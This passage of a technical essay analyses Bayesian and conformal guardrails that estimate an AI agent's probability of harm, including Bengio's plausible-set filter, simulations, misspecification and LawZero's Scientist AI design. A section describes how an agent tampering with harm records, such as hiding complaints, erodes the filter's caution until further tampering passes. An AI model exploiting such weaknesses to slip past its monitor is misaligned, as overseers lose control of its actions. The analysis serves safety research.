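| A few are mistakes or fraud | 0.07 | 1% |
| Fraud is common, and phone calls have kept it out of the log | 0.0299 | 30% |
| Nearly all are fraudulent | 0.0001 | 90% |

The average chance of harm, weighted by the posterior, is

$$0.90\times 0.001 + 0.07\times 0.01 + 0.0299\times 0.3 + 0.0001\times 0.9 \approx 0.011.$$

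With a harm cutoff of 5%, a filter that averages allows the payment.

Suppose the true theory had a prior weight of 1% and the company wants $\delta = 5\%$. The company must then set $\kappa$ just under $0.05 \times 0.01 = 0.0005$, or 0.05%. The third theory has about 3% of the combined weight of the theories ranked at or above it, so it is in the plausible set. The fourth has only 0.01% by the same measure, so it is excluded. The highest estimate in the set is 30%, so the cautious filter blocks the payment.

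If the third theory is true, the averaging filter has just approved a payment with a 30% chance of fraud. If that payment turned out to be fraudulent, the third theory's weight would rise from 3% to 84% and the average estimate for the next payment would rise to 26%, so both filters would block the next payment. The cautious filter avoids the first loss as well, because it blocks the first payment.

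The risk of leaving out the fourth theory is limited. If it also started at 1%, its weight has fallen a hundredfold, and by Ville's inequality the chance that a true theory's weight ever falls that far is at most 1%. A company that finds a 1% risk too high can lower $\kappa$, but the bound then rises sharply.

| Mass ratio $\kappa$ | Theories in the plausible set | Highest estimate of harm | Confidence, if the true theory's prior weight was 1% |
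|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | First | 0.1% | None |
| 0.05 | First and second | 1% | None |
| Just under 0.0005 | First three | 30% | 95% |
| Just under 0.0001 | All four | 90% | 99% |

At the two larger values of $\kappa$, the highest estimate is below the 1.1% average. This happens because the average includes every theory's estimate, while a small plausible set excludes the theories that predict a high probability of harm. Taking a maximum can therefore be less cautious than averaging when $\kappa$ is too large.

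Bengio and colleagues also prove a bound that is easier to compute because it doesn't require finding the plausible set, which is much harder than estimating the posterior alone. The bound is the largest product $q_t(i)\,h_i(x)$ divided by $\delta q_0$. In this example it is $0.00897/0.0005$, or about 18, which is useless to the company because no probability exceeds 1.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a more recent paper from the same research programme, returns to averaging harm over the whole posterior. It describes a guardrail that compares the log-odds of harm from releasing an output with the log-odds from withholding it, and blocks the output if the difference reaches a set limit. This can be stricter than an absolute cutoff. If refusing the payment had a 0.1% chance of causing harm, making it, with an average risk of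 1.1%, would raise the odds elevenfold, and a low limit would block it. But the paper's safety theorem measures harm by the posterior, not by the true theory, so it would apply to the 1.1% estimate even if the true risk were 30%.

### The exploding bandit

In a paper presented at the 2025 Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence, Bengio and colleagues tested the bounds in a small simulated game where a computer can calculate the posterior exactly. The game is a bandit, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payouts. It has ten arms, each with ten features that are randomly on or off. A hidden list of ten bits determines which features pay. An arm's average reward is the number of its paying features that are on, and each reward includes random noise with a standard deviation of 1.

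The agent can see the features but not the hidden list. Each of the $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible lists is a theory with equal prior weight. The agent updates its posterior after every reward and chooses arms at random, favouring those with higher expected rewards. If a reward exceeds a fixed threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The arms most likely to give high rewards are therefore the most dangerous.

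An episode lasts at most 25 steps and ends early if the filter rejects every arm. Bengio and colleagues ran 10,000 episodes for each setting and compared four filters. The first uses the largest product of weight and harm, as in the i.i.d. theorem. The second uses the plausible set, the third averages over the posterior, and the fourth uses the true theory, which would not be known in practice.

The cheating filter had almost no explosions when the cutoff $C$ was small, but many at $C = 10\%$. That cutoff allows an arm with a 10% chance of exploding, and 25 such choices lead to an explosion with probability $1 - 0.9^{25} \approx 93\%$. Even perfect knowledge of each action's risk doesn't protect a whole task if the cutoff is too high. To keep the chance of an explosion within 5% over 25 steps, the cutoff would have to be about 0.2%.

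The averaging filter had no explosions at small cutoffs but many at larger ones, and it generally earned less than the cheating filter. The plausible-set filter varied far more with $\kappa$. With $\kappa$ near 1, it seldom rejected an arm and explosions were frequent. Taking more risk increased the reward up to a point, but at $C = 10\%$ so many episodes ended early that the reward began to fall. With $\kappa$ near 0, the filter rejected almost everything, so there were few explosions and little reward. In between, it behaved much like the averaging filter, sometimes earning less with more explosions and sometimes earning more with fewer. The product filter was about as conservative as the plausible-set filter with a small $\kappa$, although the game breaks its assumptions that observations are i.i.d. and that different lists predict different rewards.

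The theorem needs a very small $\kappa$ in this game. The true list has a prior weight of 1/1,024, so for $\delta = 5\%$

$$\kappa < \frac{0.05}{1{,}024} \approx 0.00005.$$

The theorem guarantees nothing when $\kappa$ is above about 0.001. The plausible-set filter resembled the averaging filter at intermediate settings of $\kappa$, which were probably well above 0.001, so the experiment doesn't show a filter that is both useful and certified.

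In the certified setting, the filter often blocks every arm at the first step of an episode. Before the agent receives any reward, all 1,024 lists have equal weight, so they are all in the plausible set. The filter's highest estimate for an arm comes from a list under which all the arm's active features add to the reward. Bengio and colleagues set the explosion threshold at the expected average reward of the best arm, which is about 4.1. An arm with three active features could then have an average reward of 3 and a 13% chance of exploding. With a 10% cutoff, the filter blocks that arm and every arm with more active features. Most arms have more than three, and in about 57% of episodes no arm has fewer, so those episodes end before the agent has done anything. The averaging filter allows arms with up to four active features, which leaves the agent at least one choice in about 99% of episodes.

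Bengio and colleagues also checked how often the highest estimate in the plausible set was at least as high as the true chance of harm, in episodes where the agent chose arms uniformly and nothing stopped it. For larger values of $\kappa$, this happened far more often than the theorem requires, but only because of the safer arms. For arms with a 50% chance of exploding, a filter with a large $\kappa$ usually underestimated the harm. Harmless emails can mask bad payments in a conformal average in the same way. The theorem avoids this problem, but only when $\kappa$ is small enough for the theorem to apply.

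### The origin in imitation learning

The plausible set comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which studies an imitator that learns from a human demonstrator while both are at work. The environment never resets, so an early mistake can have permanent consequences. The imitator keeps a posterior over models of the demonstrator and applies the same ranking rule with the same kind of mass ratio. It picks each action with the lowest probability that any plausible model gives to the demonstrator picking it. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the imitator asks the demonstrator to act.

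The lowest probability of a human-like action corresponds to the highest probability of harm used in a filter. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the plausible set forever with probability at least $1 - \kappa/q_0$. Setting $\delta$ slightly above $\kappa/q_0$ turns this into the result for filters.

Their example is a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. A client quits if the recommendations clearly stop following the pattern that client wants. The imitator chooses among $3^{12}$ (about half a million) models of the travel agent, with $\kappa = 10^{-14}$. If all the models start with equal weight, the chance of ever losing the true one is at most about five in a billion.

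In 20 simulated runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client quit. Clients want a recommendation at three eighths of the steps, so the imitator asked for help with about 4% of recommendations. This is the most encouraging result for the approach, combining a tiny $\kappa$ with a useful amount of independent work. But the problem suits the method unusually well. The travel agent's choices are plentiful and informative, every model has the same simple form, and one of the models is exactly right.

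Cohen and colleagues also limit how often the imitator asks. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{|\mathcal{A}|}{\kappa^3}\Big(\frac{24}{q_0}+12\Big).$$

The sum is finite, so the probability of asking must tend to 0. But the bound is far too large to be useful in practice. For the travel agent, with 17 actions and equal prior weights, the right-hand side is about $2\times 10^{50}$. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on $\kappa$ unfortunate and don't know whether it can be improved. They name two main weaknesses: the list of models must include the true one, and the user must choose $\kappa$ well without knowing the true model's prior weight.

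### Overcaution

A filter that checks actions against every plausible theory may never allow anything new. The first open problem Bengio lists in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* is how to avoid underestimating harm without massively overestimating it. The theorem does not limit how far the highest estimate can exceed the true probability of harm.

The problem is worst with the broad priors that plausibly include the true theory. Bengio's earlier essay suggests representing theories as computer programs and giving a program of $L$ bits a prior weight proportional to $2^{-L}$. Suppose the true theory takes 100 bits and its prior weight is $2^{-100}$. With $\delta = 5\%$, $\kappa$ must be below about $2^{-104}$. A rival theory might copy the true one but add an exception, for example that paying a certain supplier is always fraudulent. If nothing in the data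 tests the exception, the rival loses weight only for its extra length. Even after the true theory has gained nearly all the posterior weight, the rival stays in the plausible set if the exception takes no more than about 104 bits to state, which is roughly 13 characters of text. The filter would therefore block almost any untried action that a short description can identify.

More data helps only if it bears on the exception, and the filter can prevent the company from collecting such data. If the filter blocks every payment to the supplier, the company never observes one, and the rival theory keeps its weight.

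Starting the guarantee later can reduce the problem. Cohen and colleagues suggest letting the demonstrator act for a while and then treating the posterior as a new prior. A company could do the same with its log. If it assumes that the true theory has at least 1% of the posterior weight after the log, it can use a $\kappa$ of just under 0.0005 in place of $2^{-104}$. This is valid because the supermartingale argument can start at any time. But the assumption is much stronger, and it concerns a theory the company can't identify.

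Bengio and colleagues suggest having a mentor demonstrate harmless behaviour to the agent, an idea they take from *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020). The agent in that paper seeks rewards and judges each plan by the worst result among its most plausible models of the world. It adds models in order of weight until they cover a fixed share of the posterior, such as 95%. To decide whether to hand a decision to the mentor, it samples one model of the world and one model of the mentor from its posteriors. It hands over the decision if the mentor's expected reward in that world exceeds the agent's worst-case reward by a random margin, or if the agent's worst-case reward is zero.

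Cohen and Hutter's safety theorem uses the same kind of untested exception that causes the overcaution. For any event that has never happened, such as a particular kind of catastrophe, a model can match the true world until the event occurs and then predict zero reward forever. Until the event, this catastrophic model and the true model predict the same observations, so the ratio of their posterior weights stays fixed. If the agent consults models that cover a large enough share of the posterior, the catastrophic model is always among them, and the agent avoids causing the event. This works even if nobody has described the catastrophe to the agent, provided its models are rich enough to detect the event.

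The same holds for harmless events, because the agent cannot tell whether a new event would be catastrophic or pleasant. The mentor can resolve this by causing the event for the first time. If rewards continue afterwards, the agent drops the model that predicted catastrophe. Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the agent's expected reward eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of asking for help tends to 0. This solves overcaution in principle, but the proof gives no time by which either will happen. The proof also concerns an agent that plans for reward, so a filter that judges another agent's proposals would need its own proof.

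The bookkeeper could act as a mentor in the office, but paying invoices after a successful phone call would not provide evidence against the third theory in the example, which also predicts that checked payments are harmless. The theories differ in how often a call should uncover fraud. Suppose the bookkeeper records every answer, including those for invoices the company then refuses to pay, and the chance of uncovering fraud under each theory equals its estimate of harm. If twelve calls in a row find nothing wrong, the third theory's weight falls from 3% to 0.04%. It leaves the plausible set, the highest estimate of harm drops from 30% to 1%, and the filter starts to allow these payments without a call.

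If the third theory were true, the probability of twelve clean calls in a row would be only 1.4%. The calls also expose no money to fraud, which makes them a much better source of evidence than trial payments. But they settle only the question of changed account numbers, so the agent's first contract or refund would need separate evidence.

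## When the true theory has no prior weight or the posterior is only estimated

The cautious Bayesian bound holds only if one of the company's theories is exactly right about everything the filter observes, not just about harm. Statisticians call a list of theories misspecified if the true one is missing. Jewson (2026) points out in *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* that more data gradually reduces the influence of a poor prior but generally doesn't fix misspecification.

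Bengio and colleagues note that, for i.i.d. data, the posterior can still concentrate on the theories with the lowest relative entropy from the truth. Relative entropy weights each kind of observation by how often it occurs. Harm is rare in an office agent's log, so the closest theory can be badly wrong about it.

### A theory that fits the log and misses the fraud

Suppose the company has two theories with equal prior weight. Both cover whether a proposal comes up in the morning and whether a payment to a changed account number is harmful, and each is right about one of these. One proposal in 100 is a payment to a changed account number, and the bookkeeper always finds out whether it was fraudulent.

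| | Proposals in the morning | Harm among payments to changed accounts | Relative entropy per proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth (not on the list) | 60% | 20% | 0 |
| Timetable theory | 60% | 2% | 0.0030 |
| Fraud theory | 50% | 20% | 0.0201 |

At the average rate, 500 proposals give the timetable theory about 5,300 times the weight of the fraud theory, whose weight is then 0.02%. With a mass ratio $\kappa$ of 0.05%, the fraud theory drops out of the plausible set, and the highest remaining estimate of harm is 2%, so a filter with a 5% cutoff allows payments that are fraudulent one time in five. After 1,000 proposals, the bookkeeper has seen about two frauds in ten such payments, yet the odds for the timetable theory have risen to 28 million to one.

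The company could add the missing combination to its list, but a real log has thousands of features and nobody can list every combination. It is more practical to update the weights only on whether harm occurred, given the context, and ignore how well each theory predicts the context itself. Ten payments to changed accounts then favour the fraud theory by about 20 to one. The supermartingale proof still works, because the true probabilities of harm cancel as before, and it now needs only one theory that is right about harm. But the filter ignores indirect evidence, such as a wave of suspicious emails that usually comes before fraudulent invoices.

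Jewson describes a more general version, in which the user replaces the usual measure of fit with any loss that matters for the task. Multiplying such a loss by ten leaves the best theory unchanged but makes the weights far more extreme, so the user has to calibrate the loss's scale. The meaning of a given $\kappa$ in a filter then depends on that scale.

### Posteriors that do not settle

A misspecified posterior may never converge, as the following example, adapted from Bengio and colleagues, shows. Suppose half of all invoices with changed account numbers are fraudulent, but the company has only two theories, which start with equal weight and put the figure at 10% and 90%. Each fraudulent invoice multiplies the odds for the 90% theory by nine, and each genuine one divides them by nine. The odds follow a random walk and become extreme in both directions infinitely often. Whenever genuine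 invoices outnumber fraudulent ones by four, the 90% theory has a weight of only 0.015% and the filter's highest estimate is 10%. There is a 58% chance that this happens within the first 50 invoices.

The posterior can also move away from the closest theory when a single closest theory exists. In *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, Grünwald and van Ommen (2014) tossed a fair coin for each data point. On heads, $x$ was a random number between −1 and 1 and $y$ was noise around zero. On tails, both were exactly zero. The theories were polynomial curves of increasing complexity, each assuming the same amount of noise at every point. A flat line was the best of them and started with substantial weight, but as data accumulated, the posterior moved to ever more complicated curves that predicted badly. The points at exactly zero caused this, even though they lie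 on the correct line and look like the easiest cases.

The mixture of curves predicted better than any single curve on the logarithmic measure of fit that Bayes' rule uses, so a company that checked only this measure would see nothing wrong. An office log is also full of easy cases, but Grünwald and van Ommen leave open how often the problem occurs with real data.

Putting every possible distribution on the list doesn't solve the problem either, because each theory in a continuous range can have zero weight, and Doob's theorem then allows exceptions. Freedman (1963), in *On the Asymptotic Behavior of Bayes' Estimates in the Discrete Case*, considers the theorem completely satisfactory if nature draws the truth from a known prior. But if the truth is fixed and the prior was chosen only for convenience, a statistician may need to know which truths are the exceptions.

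*Consistency of Bayes estimators of a binary regression function* describes a prior of Freedman's that gives positive weight to every neighbourhood of every distribution on the whole numbers, but whose posterior converges to the true distribution only for a topologically negligible set of distributions. Freedman and Diaconis (1983), in *On Inconsistent Bayes Estimates in the Discrete Case*, show that adding a single theory with positive weight to a well-behaved prior can make it fail.

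*On the frequentist validity of Bayesian limits* (2016) recounts that some critics objected that building Freedman's bad prior requires knowing the truth. The best-known examples of priors that fail are in Diaconis and Freedman's *On the Consistency of Bayes Estimates* (1986). *A Simple Example of Bayesian Nonparametric Inconsistency* (2026) warns against concluding from these examples that only contrived priors fail. A company with a very flexible model therefore can't rely on having given some weight to theories near the truth.

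### Tempered posteriors

The standard remedy is to learn more slowly. A tempered posterior raises the probability that each theory gives to the data to a power $w$ between 0 and 1:

$$q_t(i) \propto q_0(i)\, p_i(z_1,\dots,z_t)^{w}.$$

At $w = 1$ this is Bayes' rule, and at $w = 0$ the weights never change. Grünwald and van Ommen's method, SafeBayes, sets $w$ according to how well each successive posterior predicts the next case. It set $w$ to about 0.4 in the polynomial example, and the predictions became very good.

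If the true theory is on the list, tempering keeps the cautious bound intact. The proof needs the expected inverse weight of the true theory never to rise, and this still holds because

$$\sum_z p_*(z)^{1-w}\,p_i(z)^{w} \le 1$$

for every theory $i$. The filter becomes more cautious, since ruling out a wrong theory takes $1/w$ times as much evidence.

If the true theory has no prior weight, tempering may only delay the filter's failure. With $w = 1/2$, the fraud theory still has 1.4% of the weight after 500 proposals, so the filter still blocks payments to changed accounts. But the theory drops out after about 890 proposals, compared with 440 under Bayes' rule.

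Choosing $w$ is also difficult. *Statistical Guarantees for Data-driven Posterior Tempering* (2026) lists five kinds of method, and Jewson notes that one value of $w$ generally can't correct the uncertainty about every parameter. One recent proposal chooses $w$ by comparing the real data with data simulated from the fitted model. *When can a posterior predictive check identify the learning rate?* (2026) tests this check on the standard linear model with Gaussian noise. If the noise level is known, the check gives the same result for every $w$. If the noise level is unknown and has a standard uninformative prior, the value of $w$ that the check selects is fixed before any data are collected.

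### How a longer list lowers the weight of the truth

A company can make misspecification less likely by considering far more theories. In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio and colleagues assume that the theories considered include a correct one, and support this assumption by admitting theories written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length.

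But the bound requires $\kappa$ to be below $\delta$ times the prior weight of the true theory, and a longer list leaves less weight for each theory. The table assumes equal prior weights and $\delta = 5\%$. The last column shows how many phone calls in a row must find no fraud before the earlier theory, that 30% of payments to changed accounts are fraudulent, leaves the plausible set. It assumes that a theory that puts the rate at 0.1% ends up with nearly all the weight.

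| Theories on the list | $\kappa$ must be below | Clean calls needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0125 | 13 |
| 100 | 0.0005 | 22 |
| 10,000 | 0.000005 | 35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00000005 | 48 |

The number of calls less than quadruples as the list grows 250,000-fold, so a longer list adds relatively few calls when the theories can be tested against the data.

The trouble again comes from theories that the data don't test. If one theory in a thousand predicts that signing a contract would be harmful, a list of 100 theories most likely contains none of them, but a list of 10,000 contains about ten, and one is enough to block every contract.

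A wrong guess at the true theory's prior weight can make the guarantee much weaker than expected. With $\kappa$ at 0.05%, the probability that the guarantee fails is at most 5% if that weight is 1%, and at most 50% if it is 0.1%. If the weight is 0.05% or less, there is no guarantee.

Duplicate theories make the guess harder. If the list contains ten differently worded versions of the true theory, each may have a tenth of the weight the company had in mind. Merging them would restore the full weight, but *Safety from Honesty* points out that it can be hard to tell whether two programs describe the same model. In their earlier paper on the bound, Bengio and colleagues suggest looking for a version that needs only partial explanations, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong. Such a bound might not require any single theory to be right about the whole world, but nobody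 has yet proved one.

### How an estimated posterior can miss a dangerous theory

A computer can calculate the exact posterior for the 1,024 theories of the exploding bandit, but not for every program that might describe an office. Practical systems estimate the posterior in two main ways. Sampling draws theories at random, each with a probability close to its posterior weight, and uses the sample in place of the full list. Amortised inference trains a neural network in advance to produce such draws, or to estimate the probability of harm directly, so that the filter doesn't need a long calculation for every proposal.

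A random sample easily misses theories with little weight. In the earlier example with four theories, the one that made the cautious filter block the payment had 3% of the weight. Fifty independent draws miss it 22% of the time, and the filter then allows the payment. A theory with a weight of 0.05% is missing from 1,000 draws 61% of the time, and the company would need about 6,000 draws to have a 95% chance of finding it.

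A filter could instead search directly for alarming theories and then check whether they are plausible. The check is easier than it sounds because the rule for the plausible set only compares theories' weights with one another. The filter needs a theory's prior weight multiplied by the probability the theory gives to the data, but not the total over all theories. If the search misses some heavier theories, an alarming one qualifies as plausible more easily, so the filter errs on the side of caution. The dangerous mistake is to miss the alarming theory itself, and a search that finds no such theory doesn't show that none exists. Bengio and colleagues propose amortised methods for this search too.

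Neural networks can also miss theories because they learn mostly from what they already produce. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, builds objects step by step and is trained to produce each one with a probability proportional to its score. For a filter, the object would be a theory and the score its unnormalised posterior weight. *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025) describes a self-reinforcing loop in training. Once the network has found some high-scoring objects that are easy to reach, it keeps producing them and gets hardly any training signal from the others.

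*Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) shows this with a chain of states where only the two ends have a high score. At each state, the untrained network stops or moves on with equal probability, so it reaches the far end of a chain of $N$ steps with probability $0.5^N$, or about one in a million for 20 steps. Training on the network's own samples failed to find the right distribution in a reasonable time. A theory of fraud that combines 20 unusual details could be missed in the same way.

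The training objective can also hide the omission. Many methods minimise the relative entropy from the approximation to the true posterior. *Amortized In-Context Bayesian Posterior Estimation* (2025) notes that such methods often cover only a few of the posterior's peaks. The penalty for leaving out a theory of weight $\epsilon$ and getting everything else right is only $-\log(1-\epsilon)$. This is 0.03 for the theory that blocked the payment and 0.0005 for one with a weight of 0.05%. The omission therefore barely raises the training loss, even if it lowers the highest estimate of harm from 30% to 1%.

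Researchers are working on better coverage, which *The Tilted Sampling Problem* (2026) calls "a central practical concern". *Boosted GFlowNets* trains a sequence of networks, each directed towards what the earlier ones covered poorly, and found more varied solutions in synthetic tests and in antimicrobial peptide design. *Reinforced sequential Monte Carlo for amortised sampling* (2025) reviews methods that use Monte Carlo search to find training examples the network wouldn't produce by itself. But these methods mainly look for objects with high scores, while a filter has to find theories with very low weight. Success on such benchmarks is therefore only indirect evidence that the methods would find those theories.

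### What LawZero has published

LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit whose scientific director is Yoshua Bengio, has the most developed plan for a Bayesian filter. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposed a "Scientist AI" that would estimate the probability of harm from another system's actions. It also identified a difficulty with unfamiliar situations. If the model assigns a situation almost zero probability, its estimate of harm in that situation is close to zero divided by zero, so the filter needs to be conservative.

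*Safety from Honesty*, from July 2026, sets out the design in more detail. A neural network called the Predictor estimates the probability that a statement is true. A second component, the Explainer, proposes hidden facts that might be relevant to the statement, and the system averages the Predictor's estimates over several such proposals. The paper recommends a safety margin to allow for errors in the estimate. For example, if the estimates are within two percentage points of the exact posterior, a filter with a 5% cutoff should block at 3%.

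The margin protects only where the error limit holds. The paper assumes that, with enough training, large errors become rare among the questions the system receives, but acknowledges that a trained Predictor may still be overconfident on a few. If 1% of questions are exceptions and 1% of proposals are payments to changed accounts, the exceptions could all be questions about those payments. A conformal average can hide a bad rate on payments in the same way. The margin also corrects only for the distance from the exact posterior, which can itself be wrong if the model is misspecified.

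LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) describes the paper as a formal case that rests on assumptions, "not an absolute guarantee". The case concerns hidden goals in the Predictor and doesn't cover one-off honest mistakes, which are the main risk for a payment filter. The paper proposes experiments but reports no trained system.

According to The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI*, LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models. LawZero (2026) announced in late July that NVIDIA had donated computing resources to train and evaluate the main components at scale. In late November, LawZero's research page featured an experiment on whether language models can detect disturbances to their own internal activity, but no measurements of a Bayesian filter. The exploding bandit, which has an exact posterior,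 therefore remains the most direct test of the plausible-set method.

### Harm that occurred and harm on record

Even an exact posterior over the right theories may not settle what "harm" means, because the log contains only a reviewer's records of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two theories in their paper on the bound. Under the occurrence theory, a case is marked harmful when harm has occurred, and under the record theory, when someone records harm. As long as the records are accurate, both theories predict the same data, so the ratio of their weights never changes. Adding more accurate records therefore can't favour the occurrence theory, which is the one the company cares about.

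The theories make different predictions about actions that would corrupt the records. Suppose the office agent proposes an email rule that moves suppliers' complaints to a folder nobody reads. The record theory gives a 0.1% chance of harm, since nobody would record the harm. The occurrence theory treats the tampering itself as harmful and gives 90%. If the occurrence theory has only 1% of the posterior weight, the average estimate is about 1%, and an averaging filter with a 5% cutoff allows the rule. A cautious filter with $\kappa = 0.05\%$ has the occurrence theory in its plausible set, so it blocks the rule.

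This is how the plausible set could prevent a first act of tampering. Bengio and colleagues argue that as $\kappa$ approaches zero, both theories remain in the set with probability approaching 1 for as long as the recording process has not failed. Both theories need some prior weight, the occurrence theory must count tampering as harm, and the filter must be able to foresee that the email rule would hide complaints. A very small $\kappa$ also brings back the overcaution described earlier.

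The protection weakens quickly after a failure. Suppose the email rule gets through the filter and the log shows no harm. The occurrence theory gave that result a probability of only 10%, while the record theory gave it 99.9%, so the occurrence theory's weight falls from 1% to 0.1%. A second such failure lowers it to 0.01%. The theory is then outside the plausible set, and the filter allows further tampering.

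Honest mistakes have the same effect as tampering. Suppose 20% of payments of some kind are fraudulent and employees notice only half of the fraud. The log then shows a 10% rate, as the record theory predicts, while the occurrence theory predicts 20%. On average, about 80 payments of this kind reduce the occurrence theory's weight from 1% to below 0.05%.

A better occurrence theory would allow for faulty records, for example by assuming that 20% of the payments are fraudulent, that employees notice half of the fraud, and that they would notice none if complaints were hidden. This theory predicts the log as well as the record theory does, so neither missed fraud nor successful tampering counts against it.

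LawZero's design makes a similar distinction. According to *The Case for Scientist AI*, the training data would record most text as a fact about who claimed what, and the Predictor would estimate whether the claim is true. For example, the data would include "the reviewer marked this payment harmless" as an observation, and the Predictor would estimate a separate probability for "this payment was harmless". Bank statements and phone calls could then count as evidence of fraud even if the reviewer had found none.

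The filter would still depend on the Predictor having learned the intended meaning of "harmless" rather than something closer to "nobody complained". This is an example of "eliciting latent knowledge", the wider problem of getting a model to report what it internally represents as true. *Safety from Honesty* claims only a partial solution, because a network may hold information in a form that the Explainer cannot put into words.

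## What a record of tests and a prior can each say about rare harm

Suppose the company fixes its filter's threshold, then tests the filter on 500 new proposals and finds that no harmful action gets through. Suppose also that these proposals are exchangeable with future ones and that the reviewer labels them correctly. Conformal and Bayesian methods can both use this record to put a number on the risk that a harmful action gets through, and with a common choice of prior the two numbers are almost the same.

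### 500 tests without a harmful execution

The conformal rule counts the next action as harmful, so the smallest budget this record can support is $(0+1)/(500+1) = 1/501$, or 0.1996%.

A Bayesian needs a prior for the filter's true risk. A uniform prior treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally plausible. A filter with risk $r$ passes 500 tests with probability $(1-r)^{500}$, so the clean record shifts nearly all the weight to small values. The posterior mean is 1/502, or 0.1992%. The posterior probability that the risk is at most $r$ is

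$$1-(1-r)^{501},$$

which reaches 95% at $r = 0.596\%$.

The classical 95% confidence limit is the risk $r$ at which a clean record would have a 5% chance of occurring. For 500 tests, solving $(1-r)^{500} = 0.05$ gives 0.597%. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) traces limits of this kind to Clopper and Pearson's work in 1934. The classical limit describes the testing procedure, in that fewer than 5% of such test series would come out clean if the true risk were above 0.597%. The Bayesian limit gives a 95% probability that this particular filter's risk is below 0.596%, but only for someone who accepts the prior.

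The Jeffreys prior, another common default, gives extra weight to risks near 0 and near 1. It halves the posterior mean to 0.0998% and lowers the 95% limit to 0.38%. The uniform and Jeffreys priors are both beta distributions with parameters $a$ and $b$, and after $n$ clean tests the posterior mean is $a/(a+b+n)$. The uniform prior has $a = 1$ and the Jeffreys prior has $a = 1/2$, so the ratio of the two means stays near two however large $n$ becomes. The ratio moves toward one only when tests find harmful cases. With 25 harmful executions in 500 tests, the means would be 5.2% and 5.1%.

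### Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem

Both calculations treat the order of the cases as uninformative. Bruno de Finetti proved that this assumption already implies something like a prior. If an endless sequence of harmful and harmless outcomes is exchangeable, the probability of any particular record with $k$ harmful cases among $n$ is

$$\int_0^1 r^k(1-r)^{n-k}\,d\mu(r)$$

for some distribution $\mu$. The sequence behaves as if someone had first drawn a risk $r$ from $\mu$ and then produced each outcome independently with that risk. Exchangeability does not determine $\mu$. A Bayesian chooses one, while a conformal guarantee has to hold for all of them.

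The uniform prior comes so close to the conformal figure because it makes every number of harmful cases among 501, from 0 to 501, equally likely. After a clean record of 500, either all 501 cases are harmless or exactly one is harmful and it comes last. The second possibility is 501 times less likely than the first, because the harmful case could have been in any of 501 positions. The probability of harm on the next action is therefore 1/502. The conformal argument uses the same count of positions but requires no assumption about how many cases are harmful.

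The conformal figure limits the probability, calculated before the tests, that 500 clean cases will be followed by a harmful one. It is not the probability of harm after a clean record. Suppose a batch of 501 proposals contains exactly one harmful case and is in random order. The batch is exchangeable, and the probability that the harmful case comes last is exactly 1/501. But anyone who knew that the batch contained one harmful case and had seen 500 clean ones would be certain that the last was harmful. De Finetti's theorem does not apply to this batch, because it cannot be extended into an infinite exchangeable sequence.

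### A budget of one in a million

A 0.2% risk may be acceptable for misdirected emails but not for an action that could bankrupt the company. The table shows how many clean tests each method needs before its figure falls to one in a million.

| Method | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|
| Conformal correction | 999,999 |
| Uniform prior, posterior mean | 999,998 |
| Jeffreys prior, posterior mean | 499,999 |
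| Classical or uniform-prior 95% limit | about 3 million |
| Half the prior weight on zero risk, posterior mean | 998 |

At 500 proposals a quarter, the office agent would take 500 years to produce 999,999 cases.

In the last row, the company gives 50% probability to this kind of harm never getting past the filter and spreads the other 50% evenly over all possible risks. After $n$ clean tests, the posterior mean is $1/(n+2)^2$, and the 95% upper limit is zero after 18 tests. The tests alone do not justify this confidence, because a filter with a true risk of 0.01%, a hundred times the budget, passes 998 tests about 90% of the time. A clean record also cannot refute the belief in zero risk. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the classical lower limit is zero whenever the sample contains no harmful case.

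### When structure can replace millions of tests

A low estimate of the chance of a rare harm deserves more trust if it comes from a link between that harm and events the company can observe. Suppose a forged invoice does damage only if it gets past the filter, the bookkeeper's phone call, and the bank's check of the payee's name. The company tests each of these three checks on 100 forged invoices, and each check stops all 100. If the chances of passing the three checks multiply, the 95% confidence limit on the chance of passing all of them is just under one in a million. Reaching the same limit by testing the complete chain would take about three million forged invoices, all of them stopped.

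The multiplication is the weak point. Suppose one forged invoice in 200 comes from an insider who can defeat every check. If the company draws fresh forgeries at random for each check, there is a 22% chance that all 300 tests show no misses, even though the true risk is 0.5%, 5,000 times the limit. Testing the later checks on forgeries that had passed the earlier ones would reveal the problem, but these may be too rare to collect.

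Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues apply the same arithmetic to dangerous tasks that an AI agent can complete only by passing several milestones. Their example is a 2024 evaluation by Phuong and colleagues, in which two Gemini 1.0 models failed all ten unguided runs at each of four milestones. From this record, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculate with 97.5% confidence that the chance of any success in 166 complete attempts is at most 1%, or about one in 16,600 per attempt. Forty failed runs of the whole task would support a limit of only 8.8% per attempt.

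Phuong and colleagues had reported a 97.5% Bayesian limit of just under one in 2,700, using independent uniform priors. So using a prior does not always produce the stronger claim. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues decline to compare the two limits because these are different kinds of statement.

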